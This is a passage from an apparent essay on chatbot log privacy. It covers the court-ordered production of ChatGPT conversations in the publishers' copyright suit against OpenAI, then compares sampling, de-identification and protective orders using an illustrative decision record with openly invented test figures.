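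OpenAI also had precedents. In 2006 a California court considering a demand for Google search data rejected the argument that there are "no privacy issues" when nobody is identifiable. In *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), the federal appeals court for New York refused to let the SEC obtain thousands of wiretapped conversations before they were narrowed to the relevant ones. In 2021 a New York judge in a case about the weight-loss company Noom had the parties use search terms to find the relevant coaching chats, because the rest contained personal and irrelevant material.

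In December, OpenAI (2025) accused the Times of inconsistency. The Times had successfully resisted handing over its own staff's chats with OpenAI's models, arguing that they contained confidential material. OpenAI asked why people outside the lawsuit deserved less protection than one of the parties. That is a good question, though reporters can claim a legal privilege for their work that most chatbot users can't.

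One of the publishers' briefs was sealed, so part of their reply is known only from OpenAI's rebuttals. The publishers argued that OpenAI had gone back on an agreement, that the protective order was enough, and that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy. They also cited a finding that users seek information in 14 to 24% of ChatGPT conversations, and counted those conversations as relevant. OpenAI replied that some requests for information, such as how to poach an egg, have nothing to do with newspapers.

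The publishers' better argument concerned OpenAI's defence that its use of their articles is fair use, partly because people mostly use ChatGPT for other things. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that the publishers wanted the logs to test this defence as well as to find copied text. A search for copied text would leave out the conversations relevant to the defence. OpenAI offered to have software classify those conversations by topic, but the publishers would then have had to trust labels produced by their opponent's tools.

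Judge Wang refused to reconsider in early December. She found that conversations with no copied text were relevant to fair use, and that three safeguards kept the burden on users small: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification and the protective order. According to eWeek, the protections included an "attorneys' eyes only" designation, which normally keeps material from the parties' own staff. That same week she directed OpenAI to give the sample to the book authors suing it.

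District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed the orders on 5 January 2026, writing that Judge Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against relevance (quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he also reasoned that no authority required a judge to choose the least burdensome method of production. He distinguished *Rajaratnam* because it involved secret and possibly illegal recordings, whereas ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily and OpenAI kept them lawfully.

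The point about voluntary disclosure distinguishes wiretaps well enough, but it doesn't do much to show that users accepted this particular audience.

### After the January ruling

By then OpenAI had already delivered the logs, on 15 December, in an unusable form. News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' later motion for sanctions, reports over 19 billion redactions, which Judge Wang calculated as more than a thousand per log. OpenAI had warned in November that it would strengthen its de-identification if it had to hand over everything, but the publishers complained that it had even masked links to their own articles, according to MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI*. OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January.

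The judge counted de-identification as a safeguard in December, then ordered OpenAI to undo some of it in January. The January order was probably right, because the case needed links to newspaper articles as evidence. But each redaction OpenAI reversed made users' privacy depend more on the restrictions on who could read the logs.

The volume also grew in March 2026, when Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations from before it added a filter against reproducing protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the parties were to settle the privacy guardrails afterwards. The total was now more than five times the 20 million that Judge Stein had accepted two months earlier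 as one of three reasons for calling the burden small.

In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding its ability to search its logs and for deleting billions of conversations. They want to bar it from relying on the 20 million chosen conversations, partly because it had deleted more than a million of those originally chosen and replaced them with others. OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). The underlying claims were still open in late November. Judge Stein had given the publishers until 25 November to seek a ruling without trial on ChatGPT's outputs, with the last brief due on 18 December, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows the litigation.

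The case also affected chats that users thought they had deleted. In May 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all logs it would otherwise delete. *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended the continuing duty that October, with some exceptions. A lawsuit can therefore suspend the deletion date in a privacy policy, and the operator should allow for this when deciding what to collect.

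If a chat stays private after the names are removed, as OpenAI argues, then so do the chats OpenAI shows to contractors under Project Lily. Two users have since filed a proposed class action over such reviews, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

### What stripping did and what restricted access did

The three safeguards in the ChatGPT case protect people in different ways, and it helps to work through them for one person.

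Suppose OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, 50 of them the pharmacist's, and drew the 20 million at random. Each of hers then had a 0.1% chance of selection, so the chance that the sample included at least one was about 5%. If it did, the chance that it included a second was about 1 in 40. Sampling thus kept most users out and broke up the histories of the rest, which protects against both naming and inference, but it does not change the content of the conversations selected. If the extra 88 million were drawn the same way, her chance of being included would rise to about 24%.

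De-identification made it harder to name her if her conversation was selected. According to OpenAI, it was not meant to remove the medical and financial details, so it did little to prevent attribute inference.

The protective order left the text unchanged, so a lawyer who read the chat could infer everything a stranger could infer from a public copy. The order limited how many people could read the chat and what they could do with their conclusions. Advertisers and the user's employer and insurer were not among the permitted readers. OpenAI correctly argued, quoting *Rajaratnam*, that such an order doesn't prevent the first disclosure, but most of the harm from an inference comes from people who can act on it.

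If a copy of the logs leaked, the protection from restricted access would disappear, leaving only the protection from sampling and stripping. Nearly all of the protection against attribute inference from a selected conversation would be lost. The January ruling therefore gives little support to a company that wants to publish or sell stripped logs, because neither plan includes a protective order.

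### A record of the decision

In a written record, the operator has to state which of these protections it relies on. The record needs an entry for each recipient, because the outside data and the possible harm depend on who receives the log. The example below covers two uses of the pharmacist's stripped log. Its test results are invented and represent tests on 300 volunteers' logs that the operator stripped in the same way, since a rate can't be calculated from a single log.

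| Entry | University team on the operator's computers | Public download |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Five named researchers, under contract, with no web access | Anyone, including her colleagues |
| Outside data available | What the five already know. None has links to Calderwick | Hospital staff page, party photographs, the managers' inboxes, anything published later |
| Attributes at stake | Health, income, possible religion, her children's age | The same |
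| Tests run | Count of people who fit. Attribute guesses by two models, recorded by name, version and settings | The same, plus naming attempts by an agent with web search |
| Residual naming rate | 0 of 300, so up to about 1% | 24 of 300 named correctly and 6 wrongly |
| Residual inference rate | Field of work right for 71%, against 22% without the log. Weekly treatment right in 6 of the 10 most confident guesses, against 5% of all users | The same |
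| Date for retesting | In six months, or when the team gets a stronger model | None that would help |
| Decision | Allow for six months, with the town and the twins' birthday removed first | Refuse |

Both columns have the same inference rates because the text is the same. The university team gets access only because the operator has decided that five researchers under contract may learn these things about an unnamed woman. The operator should record that reason, because "the log is de-identified" would equally justify the public download.

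The 1% in the first column is a limit for volunteers in general. The pharmacist is easier to find than most, so the operator removes the town and the twins' birthday even for the smaller audience.

The retesting date matters because attackers improve quickly, as the AgentDoxx tests showed. Some HIPAA experts certify data for only a limited period for similar reasons. But a new test is useful only if the operator can still act on the result. If the rates have risen in six months, the operator can close the researchers' accounts, but it can't recall a file that strangers have downloaded.
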